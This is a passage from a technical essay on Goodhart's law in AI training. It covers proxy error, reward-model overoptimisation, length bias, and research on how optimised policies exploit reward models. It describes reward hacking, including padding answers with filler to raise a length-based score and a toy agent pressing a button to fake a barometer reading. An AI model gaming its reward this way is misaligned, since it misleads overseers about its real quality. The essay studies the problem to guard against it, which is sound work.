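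This evidence is encouraging but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and 16,000 samples would miss a one-in-10,000 fault about a fifth of the time. More importantly, the tests measured only U, because nobody supplied the true values needed to calculate X. A light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, as Kwa and colleagues argue, because a heavy tail in X would have to be cancelled by one in V. But it gives no evidence that X is independent of V.

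More recent work has mostly measured scores too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. It therefore adds artificial heavy-tailed signals to test its proposed remedy, a penalty based on Rényi divergence. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the shape of the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found that it varied widely. However, their scores have a fixed maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to it, which is different from having rare, enormous errors.

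*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) finds that the severity of language models' mistakes is heavy-tailed. This concerns the true value V more than the proxy's error X. If a reward model overlooks a terrible mistake, its error is large, but the answer scores only as well as a flawless one, so it doesn't outscore other answers by an enormous margin.

Gui and colleagues come closest to measuring the error directly, because they used tasks with answers that a program can check. They took a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt and tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared how often the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct with the average for all responses. The top eighth was at least as accurate as average in 59 combinations. The other six were all on one set of programming problems.

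In three of these six, selection did harm from the start. Best-of-32 with a Starling 7B model, probably the one Kwa and colleagues tested, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. InternLM2-7B lowered it by 17.1 points and Nemotron-340B by 7.6. Independent noise can't make selection worse than choosing at random, however heavy its tail. These reward models' errors must therefore depend on whether the program is correct, and no one could have learned that from the scores alone.

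The same experiment tested what predicts such failures. Gui and colleagues looked for cases where a lower n, chosen on half of the data, improved results on the other half. A measure of how spread out the top scores were did worse than chance at identifying these cases. Two measures that use correct answers did very well, and the difference between them was within the margin of error. One is how often the reward model ranks a correct response above an incorrect one, and the other is how often its top-scoring responses are correct. For searches of up to 32 candidates, an ordinary accuracy test on the right task seems to give adequate warning. These results don't extend to searches of thousands.

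### When the error depends on the goal

Gao and colleagues' experiment is similarly puzzling, because V eventually fell even though the reward models were of a kind that appears light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the goal explains the fall. A small example shows that slight dependence is enough.

Suppose V is 1 for half of all outcomes and −1 for the other half. The noise is normal and averages zero for both, but its standard deviation is 1 for the good outcomes and 3 for the bad ones.

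| Keep outcomes with U above | Share kept | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.5% | −0.95 |

Mild selection helps because good outcomes score higher on average, but strong selection favours the outcomes with the most variable scores, which here are the bad ones. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal noise and a bounded V, a sufficiently strong search ends at the value of V where the noise is greatest. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

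Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample. V is standard normal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outcomes with V in that range and large positive noise, so the average V at those scores can't grow without limit. They put the limit of that average at 0, but it should be 1, because outcomes with higher V in that range need less noise to reach the same score.

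El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. Only its tail changes, becoming heavier as V falls. V has no lower limit in their model, and strong enough selection drives it towards minus infinity. An evaluator can therefore be unsafe to optimise even if it is unbiased and equally accurate on average for good and bad outcomes.

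Majka and El-Mhamdi study the simplest form of dependence, where V and X are jointly normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. The covariance of V with U is then a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so by the same argument as before

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With c = 0 this is the earlier formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than X, which ensures that a + c is positive and V rises with U. Without this assumption, the slope can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2, or −0.25, and best-of-1,000 gives an average V of −1.15. But this proxy's correlation with V is already −0.35 before any selection, so a small test on ordinary outputs would reveal the problem. As long as everything is jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with V on ordinary outputs stays useful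 however strong the selection is.

Negative covariance can also help. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, V rises by 1.25 for each unit of U, because the proxy underrates the best outcomes. But this slope measures the gain in V per unit of score rather than per candidate. With these variances, best-of-n selection raises V by almost the same amount whether c is −1.5 or zero.

Their second example has heavy-tailed error, and there V falls to its minimum. V is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. The error X is at least η, and its tail depends on V:

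P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)).

The parameter b sets how fast the tail thins. A low v makes the exponent small, so worthless outcomes have by far the largest errors. Among outcomes with U above a high threshold m, the average V is about (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 1, b = 3 and m = 100, that average is about 0.0001.

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a lighter tail (a larger b) makes V fall faster as the threshold rises. This surprising result depends on measuring optimisation by the threshold. A lighter tail also makes outcomes above a given threshold rarer, and their share of all outcomes is about (η/m)^(b−1), the same as the average V. The average V is therefore eventually about equal to the fraction of outcomes kept, whatever b is, so a lighter tail no longer looks worse when optimisation is measured by selectivity. In this model, selecting the top 1 in 10,000 by U destroys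 nearly all the value whenever the search is strong enough for the formula to hold.

### Correcting for noise

Developers who know the variances can also use the formula for E[V | U = u] to correct the scores. Multiplying each score by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) gives an estimate of V that is right on average, even for the winner. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves estimates towards the average. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage removes the optimiser's curse without changing which candidate wins.

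When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the winner. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, a bad action usually had the highest estimate because the noise was $100 for the bad actions and $2 for the good ones. The ten true values average −$5 with a standard deviation of $15, so shrinkage leaves the precise estimates with 98 per cent of their distance from −$5 and the noisy ones with 2 per cent. An estimate of $150 for a bad action shrinks to about −$2, while an estimate of $10 for a good action stays near $10. To win, a bad action would need an initial estimate of over $650, which will practically never happen.

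Shrinkage can even correct for the one-in-10,000 fault. If developers know about the fault, they can calculate that a score of 6 implies an average V of 2.9, while a score of 8 implies −1.0, because nearly every output that scores 8 has the fault. Choosing the candidate with the highest corrected score from 100,000 gives a V of nearly 2.9, compared with 1.06 when the highest raw score is chosen from the same 100,000 candidates.

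Shrinkage can correct for a fault in the proxy only if developers know how often the fault occurs and how much it adds to the score, and developers who knew that could probably fix the proxy. Shrinkage based on a normal model would leave the faulty outputs ranked highest. Shrinkage works well for noise whose size people have measured, but it gives little protection against errors nobody has noticed.

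A second, independent measurement requires less knowledge. In the normal model, the best-of-1,000 winner scores 4.58 on average, but a fresh measurement of that winner would average 2.29, the average of its true V. The average difference between the two scores is the size of the optimiser's curse, and calculating it requires no assumptions about variances. Repeating the comparison at several values of n would also show where V starts to fall. The second measurement is unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose the winner.

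Developers could instead choose by the average of both measurements. Averaging two independent scores halves the variance of the noise and raises the V of the best-of-1,000 pick from 2.29 to 2.65. Scoring candidates twice can also work better than searching more of them. With 1,000 scorings available, scoring 500 candidates twice gives a V of 2.48, compared with 2.29 for scoring 1,000 candidates once.

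Averaging is much weaker against rare, enormous errors, because a single one still dominates an average of a few scores. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out heavy tails, and it does smooth out typical errors. Suppose two evaluators each have the one-in-10,000 fault, independently. With 100,000 candidates, choosing by the average score gives a V of about 1.5. Choosing by the lower of the two scores gives about 3.5, because an output benefits from the fault only if it affects both evaluators' scores for that output, which happens once in 100 million outputs.

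The same commenter doubted that real evaluators are ever independent, since people who rate something separately still share many biases. Reward models trained on similar data probably share errors too. If the noise in any two evaluators' scores has a correlation of 0.5, averaging infinitely many of them removes only half of the noise variance, which is no better than averaging two independent evaluators. The rate of a fault that all of them share stays at one in 10,000 however many evaluators there are, and taking the lowest score doesn't remove the fault. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave designing better ways to combine proxies to future work.

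## Extremal error: when the search leaves the region where the proxy was learned

Extremal error is almost absent in the ordinary range and grows once the search goes beyond it, whereas independent noise distorts ordinary scores about as much as extreme ones. A proxy can therefore pass every test on ordinary outcomes and still fail when the search goes further. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this failure to two causes, a model that is too simple and a change of regime.

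For an example of a model that is too simple, suppose that the quality V of an answer depends on its length L, in hundreds of words, as V = L − 0.1L². Quality peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000. If developers have only seen answers of 50 to 150 words, the line of best fit is about U = 0.8L + 0.09, which is never wrong by more than 0.02 in that range. At 500 words the line gives 4.09 when V is 2.5, and at 1,000 words it gives 8.09 when V is 0. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of the human taste for sugar, which guided people to nutritious food when sugar was scarce but makes them less healthy now that sugar is plentiful.

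Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate a change of regime with wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. An engineer who learned the relation from measurements on towers could have exactly the right rule for those heights and still be wrong higher up.

More data from the ordinary range can show that a model is too simple. If each quality judgement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 40,000 judged answers of 50 to 150 words would be enough to show that the relationship is curved, not straight. But no number of tower measurements would show what the wind does above the boundary layer.

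### A boundary that ignores the correlation

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes a mathematical example in which U and V follow a joint normal distribution, except that points outside a large circle are impossible. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5, so U² + V² can't exceed 25.

Without the circle, outcomes with a score of u would have an average V of 0.8u and a standard deviation of 0.6. The circle removes outcomes with V above √(25 − u²). At a score of 3 this limit is 4, far above the average of 2.4, so the circle removes very few outcomes. At a score of 4 the limit is 3, which is below the average of 3.2 that the correlation predicts.

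| Score (U) | Highest possible V | Average V without the circle | Average V inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.58 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| 3.66 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 2.18 | 3.60 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Average V peaks at 2.71, where U is about 3.66. Only about one draw in 15,000 has a higher U, so a tester who examines 1,000 random outcomes has a 6 per cent chance of seeing any beyond the peak. The tester would measure a correlation of about 0.8 whether or not the circle existed.

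How much harm this does depends on how the search works. With best-of-n, the average V rises from 2.00 at n = 100 to 2.49 at n = 1,000 and 2.67 at n = 10,000. It then falls slowly, to 2.39 at n = 1 million and 1.75 at n = 1 billion, because random draws almost never land near the point where U is 5. A search that adjusts an outcome step by step to raise U could reach that point directly, and V there is 0.

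### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models that were small by today's standards. A gold model with 6 billion parameters stood in for V. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. V first rose and then fell with both methods.

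One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

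Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and two positive constants, A and B, that depend on the proxy. V peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| V above its starting level | d(A − Bd) | d(A − B log d) |
| Slope of V | A − 2Bd | A − B − B log d |
| Value of d at the peak | A/(2B) | e^(A/B − 1) |
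| V at the peak | A²/(4B) | B·e^(A/B − 1) |
| KL at which V is back to its starting level | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The highest best-of-n score occurs at a distance of A/(2B), which a figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the score itself. For example, if A is 1 and B is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates, with V at 1.25. Halving B doubles the peak value of V and moves the peak to 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates. No one would reach that peak in practice, though in the formula V still falls without limit beyond it. The formulas were fitted to data, not derived from theory. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

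### Why ordinary noise does not explain the fall

The discount formula for regressional error shows that expected V cannot fall as the score rises when V and independent noise are both normal. The same is true of any independent noise whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Laplace or uniform noise, because a higher score is then at least as strong evidence of a better outcome as a lower score is. With standard normal noise, for example, an outcome with a V of 1 is about 12 times as likely as one with a V of 0 to score 3, and about 90 times as likely to score 5.

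This argument doesn't cover every light-tailed error. The one-in-10,000 fault in the previous section was light-tailed and independent of V, but V still dipped because the fault gave the error a second, separate cluster of values.

Gao and colleagues prove a narrower version, for a normally distributed V with noise that is either normal or confined to a very small range. They conclude that their curves must involve some other kind of noise or another variety of Goodhart's law. They suspect extremal Goodhart and attribute the constant B mostly to it, and the difference between A and the slope of the proxy's own score to regressional Goodhart. Noisy labels can't be the cause, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent.

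Extremal error is easy to imagine in reinforcement learning, where the model starts to write answers unlike any in the training data. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but the answers it selects can still be very unusual. The proxies learned from at most 180,000 answers, of which only about three would be expected to rank in the top 1/60,000 for their prompts. They therefore had almost no examples of the kind of answer best-of-60,000 selects. But the experiment can't separate this explanation from the one Kwa and colleagues prefer, in which the error depends on V throughout the distribution.

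### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave a higher peak. Under best-of-n, A and B both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep A the same for all sizes and let only B fall as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved V substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that error.

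A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. The KL at which V peaked and the gap between U and V were almost the same for both models. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only these two sizes.

A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model closer to where it began, but at any given KL it didn't improve V, and it increased the gap between proxy and gold. This result may depend on the training settings used.

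They also calculated what might happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh judgements during optimisation. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and that A and B stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(A − B log(d/k)), and the total is

V = d(A − B log d + B log k).

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. With ten rounds, the model could cover ten times the distance, or a hundred times the KL, before V began to fall. This is very optimistic, and Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. At a fixed distance, each additional round helps less than the one before, because the gain grows with log k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but its benefits shrink with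 each round.

All these results concern the gap between two models, not any difference between the gold scores and what people want.

### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now train language models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO has no separate proxy for a search to exploit, yet V still rises and then falls.

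In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured V as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. With all three methods, V rose and then fell as KL grew. Models with a loose constraint usually did best after training on a quarter of the data, and got worse during the rest of the first pass.

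The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula is right, and the two give very different values far beyond the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that has three possible answers. The training data contain two comparisons, one in which the first answer beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. Any model that gives these two answers equal probability, however small, satisfies DPO's training objective. A model that splits its output evenly between them therefore has the same training error as one that almost always gives the third answer, which appears in neither comparison, even if the third answer is terrible.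 Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the objective has many such solutions.

Developers' usual tests gave little warning of the decline. Each trained model implies a reward for every answer, based on how much training changed that answer's probability. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of this reward on preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

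Model size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiment. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined less and, under IPO, hardly at all. The smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Does a better proxy remove the turn?

In the circle, improving the correlation doesn't remove or delay the turn, because the boundary doesn't depend on the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the peak in average V from 2.71 to 3.21, but the peak still comes at a score that only about one draw in 16,000 exceeds. V is also still zero where U is 5.

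In other settings, a better proxy does remove the turn. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with finitely many states and actions. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces in the space of state and action frequencies that Skalse and colleagues used, and U and V each rise steadily in one direction across that solid.

Training moves a policy in the direction that raises U fastest. If the directions of U and V are less than 90 degrees apart, V rises too, until the policy meets a face of the solid. The policy must then move along that face, which can raise U while lowering V. Suppose U and V are about 37 degrees apart and have the same strength. In the interior, each step adds 1 to U and 0.8 to V. If the policy then meets a face that turns it 60 degrees away from U, on the side away from V, each step adds 0.5 to U and subtracts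 0.12 from V. If the face turns it only 45 degrees, V still rises by 0.14 a step.

The search ends at a corner of the solid. If V has a single best corner, every proxy that points in nearly the same direction as V has the same best corner, so even unlimited optimisation of the proxy maximises V. Karwowski and colleagues found that if the angle between the proxy and V is large enough, the policy ends at a different corner and V can fall. They simulated grid worlds, trees and random environments with proxies at many angles from V, and V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases.

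How close a proxy needs to be depends on the number of corners, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. A solid with enough corners may resemble a sphere, where any difference in direction leads to a different end point. The angle also differs from an ordinary correlation. In the circle, U and V have a correlation of 0.8 among common outcomes, but their directions are 90 degrees apart in the space of possible outcomes.

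Language models are much too large for anyone to measure this geometry, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest V that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of log M.

Their theory explains why the growth might be so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if nothing is known about any other answer, a search can't do better on average than choosing the best of these. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is on average at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is about 4.2 for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only a quarter. The gain is also at most √(2K) standard deviations at a KL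 divergence of K nats, which suggests setting K at roughly log M. Doubling the safe KL then requires squaring the number of comparisons, such as from 1,000 to a million.

The square-root form explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation, but for the smallest proxy, growth with log M itself fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. The theory also leaves out generalisation. It assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, but a reward model is useful only because they do. The theory limits how high V can rise and doesn't predict how fast V falls afterwards. On this evidence, more data raises the peak and probably allows more optimisation, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

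Greater accuracy on ordinary data doesn't always help even that much. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to train other models in creative writing. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. V was the judgement of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

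The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that gave only a verdict trained a policy with a higher peak V. One reasoning judge also produced better results when its own training stopped at 79.2 per cent accuracy than when it continued to 82.3 per cent. In one set of runs, a policy trained by an accurate reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained by the same judge before the judge had any special training peaked lower but finished at 542.

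The reasoning and verdict-only judges also differed in how they were trained, so Raychev and colleagues don't conclude that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit. The result does show that a judge's accuracy on human stories can be a poor guide to its accuracy on stories an optimised policy writes. Larger judges usually helped, including judges larger than the policy they trained. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, increasing a verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. For reasoning judges, the gains stopped at 8 billion.

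A more capable policy may reach the turn sooner. Under a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps. The 2022 finding that policy size made little difference compared peaks by KL, so the results might be consistent if a larger policy travels further in each step. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists other mixed evidence. Larger models overoptimise less under direct methods, but more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards. An amount of training that is safe for one policy may therefore be too much for its successor, even with the same proxy.

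A program that checks answers may avoid part of the problem. A proof checker has no training data for the search to move away from, and it applies the same rules to a strange proof as to a familiar one. Extremal error can still arise if passing the check correlates with V only in ordinary cases, as with the number of nails a factory makes.

### Detecting the turn without access to the goal

Developers can't detect the turn from the proxy's score, because U keeps rising through it. They can't detect it from the original training data either without further assumptions. In the length example, quality might follow the curve or keep rising in a straight line. The two possibilities are almost identical for answers of 50 to 150 words and give the same U everywhere. To tell them apart, developers have to judge some longer answers or already know something about how quality depends on length.

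Karwowski and colleagues show what one such piece of knowledge can achieve. Suppose that developers know the directions of U and V differ by at most an angle θ. If training is moving at an angle φ from U, it could be moving at an angle of φ + θ from V. V is certain to rise as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as requiring

gain in U per unit of distance > sin θ × (the gain when moving directly towards U).

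Training should stop once the gain falls below this level. With θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 0.6, so in the earlier example training would stop at the face where each step adds only 0.5 to U. The rule does not use V itself, and it prevented every decline in the simulations.

The early-stopping rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any V within the angle might fall, even if the actual V would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule also gives no protection if the true angle is larger than developers think, and the most direct way to estimate the angle is to measure V.

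The amount of training data gives a rougher guide. If the safe KL is about log M, 300,000 comparisons would allow roughly 12.6 nats. But the theory determines this figure only up to a constant, and Aouad and colleagues chose each peak by looking at the gold scores. They also used 8,192 answers per prompt, which can't represent a KL above about 9 nats, so they didn't test the limit for their largest datasets.

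Developers can also compare several proxies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes ensembles of reward models as a common way to estimate uncertainty. If the models agree on ordinary answers but start to disagree as optimisation continues, the search has probably left the region where they are reliable. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. One of the cited papers, by Eisenstein and co-authors, found that ensembles do not eliminate it, according to its title.

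This check fails when models share an error, which also limits the benefit of averaging. Suppose several teams each fit a straight line to their own 10,000 answers of 50 to 150 words, with the same noise as before. For an answer of 1,000 words, their predictions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.16, but every prediction would be about 8 points too high. The teams might take their close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Comparing models that generalise in different ways would give a better warning.

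A few measurements of V on the winners of a search are far more informative than many on random outcomes. In the circle, average V is 2.67 for best-of-10,000 and 2.39 for best-of-a-million. If each judgement of V has noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 260 judgements of winners at each search strength would reliably detect this decline, while 1,000 judgements of random outcomes would almost certainly miss it.

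These checks are only as reliable as the judge that supplies V, and a model judge is itself reliable only in some region of inputs. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94 per cent of the stories a policy wrote at its peak began with the same line, yet their gold judge rated them highly. A different model then compared 80 pairs of the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from training with verdict-only judges in 42 pairs, which is close to chance.

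## Causal error: when acting on the proxy bypasses the goal

Causal error happens when a system raises the proxy U in a way that bypasses the goal V. Unlike extremal error, it can happen at ordinary scores.

For example, suppose that informative answers tend to be both better and longer. Let I be an answer's informativeness, and let

V = I + a and L = I + b,

where L is length and I, a and b are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Length itself has no effect on quality, but developers use it as the proxy. The covariance of V and L is 1 and the variance of L is 2, so an answer that is one unit longer is on average half a unit better.

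Choosing the longest of 1,000 natural answers therefore gives a length of 4.58 and a V of 2.29, the same figures as for ordinary noise. Padding an average answer with filler to the same length does not raise V. If each unit of filler also lowers quality by 0.1 units, V keeps falling as the padding continues.

| Answer | Length (U) | V if filler is harmless | V if filler costs 0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
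| Average answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Average answer, padded | 4.58 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Longest of 1,000, then padded | 27.5 | 2.29 | 0 |

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant's list of places to intervene includes the shared cause, which in the length example is informativeness. If training gives every answer an informativeness of 3, the average V rises to 3. The remaining differences in length come only from b, which has nothing to do with quality, so choosing the longest answer no longer helps. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests are less closely related. The students may still be better off, but their scores are a worse guide to further improvement.

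An intermediary lies on the path from the goal to the metric. The number of sentences plays a similar role in the example, because informative answers need more sentences and more sentences make an answer longer. An instruction to always write twenty sentences raises the average length without making the answers more informative. It also weakens the link between length and informativeness, because every answer has twenty sentences regardless of how informative it is.

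Padding is metric manipulation because it changes length without affecting V. An agent may manipulate a metric on purpose, but causal error doesn't require intent.

Causal error can occur even when the model starts out accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and invalidate the model. Better predictions of the undisturbed wind would not prevent this.

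### Selecting outcomes instead of changing them

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) reports a small experiment in which a learning system can either select outcomes or intervene, the distinction behind Garrabrant's test. A simulated dog must decide whether to wear a coat on a walk. It sees a barometer that shows the air pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time, and high pressure brings sun 90 per cent of the time. The dog can wait for a high reading or press a button that sets the barometer to high.

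A walk without a coat earns 8 points in sun and loses 8 in rain. Such a walk averages 5.12 points after a genuine high reading, because the chance of sun is 82 per cent, but zero after a press of the button, because the chance is 50 per cent. Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each without showing them the pressure. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points, while A2C never did and averaged 4.15.

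Both algorithms received the true reward, so the error arose in what DQN learned about the barometer. Ashton suspects that DQN confused genuine high readings with those that followed a press, because its memory didn't record the previous action. This is a toy problem, and Ashton accepts that letting the system observe its earlier actions might solve it. Still, the result weakens Garrabrant's early view, in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that AI systems rarely face causal Goodhart and can easily avoid it when they do.

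Garrabrant's test works best when the proxy predicts the goal among the outcomes being compared. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, and if they are all equally informative, the longest is no better than the rest. If four fifths of the variance in informativeness lies between prompts, an answer that is one unit longer than others to the same prompt is only a sixth of a unit better. When the shared cause is held fixed, Manheim and Garrabrant regard selection as closer to extremal Goodhart.

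Selection can also favor padding that the base system already produces. For example, a rare answer that got stuck repeating itself would do the same kind of harm as the one-in-10,000 fault discussed earlier. Small amounts of natural filler do much less harm. If each unit of b lowers quality by 0.1 units, choosing longer answers still raises V by 0.45 units per unit of length.

### The price of the cheapest route

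When a system can change its answers, how far V rises depends mainly on how much effort the system needs to raise U without raising V. Suppose that increasing informativeness by i takes i²/2 units of effort, so each further increase is harder than the last. Filler always takes 2 units of effort per unit of length, because the thousandth repetition is as easy as the first. Training that increases length with the least effort will raise i to 2 and put all further effort into filler.

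| Total effort | Informativeness | Filler | Length (U) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 42 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 0 |

If filler took only half a unit of effort, V would peak at 0.5. If the system couldn't pad at all, V would reach 9.2 with 42 units of effort. Real training doesn't always find the route that takes the least effort, and may find it late, so V could rise for a long time before it starts to fall.

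Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to behave much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. In this model, it does under best-of-n, where V rises by half a unit per unit of length. It doesn't under reinforcement learning, where V levels off when filler is harmless and falls when filler lowers quality, whereas independent normal noise never makes V fall. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised models in their other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable, so filler does seem to lower quality in practice.

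Causal error might therefore explain part of the fall in V attributed to extremal Goodhart. It probably isn't the main explanation, because V also fell under best-of-n, which can't create new kinds of answers.

### Why reward models learn to score length

Developers don't usually reward length directly, but a reward model can learn to do so from people's judgements. Suppose it measures informativeness through a reading M = I + m, where m is independent noise with variance 1. The best prediction of V from M and L is then (M + L)/3. Each extra unit of length therefore adds a third of a unit to the score, although length has no effect on quality. More training data won't remove this weight, because the weight is correct for predicting the quality of natural answers. A more accurate reading reduces the weight but doesn't eliminate it. If the variance of m were 0.1, the weight would be 1/12.

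*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar situation, in which a hidden variable drives both content and length while preferences depend only on content. The standard reward model rewarded length even when only length increased. A causal version, which first removed the variation that length could predict, gave length a weight near zero across 100 repetitions. The true effect of length was zero by construction, so the simulation shows that the correction can work when the causal structure is known.

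Developers could also remove the correlation between score and length, but length could still affect the score. In the example, M − L/2 is uncorrelated with length among natural answers, but it subtracts half a unit for every unit of filler, so a system can raise its score by shortening its answers.

| Score | Correlation with length | Change in score per unit of filler | V at best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
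| (M + L)/3, the best predictor | 0.87 | +0.33 | 2.65 |
| M, the reading alone | 0.50 | 0 | 2.29 |
| M − L/2, with the correlation removed | 0 | −0.50 | 1.32 |

The best score therefore depends on how developers use it. Including length helps when they are selecting among natural answers, but M is safer for training a system that can pad, even though it predicts quality less well and still correlates with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them. A correction that treats all of the correlation with length as bias can remove part of what people want.

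### Length bias in current reward models

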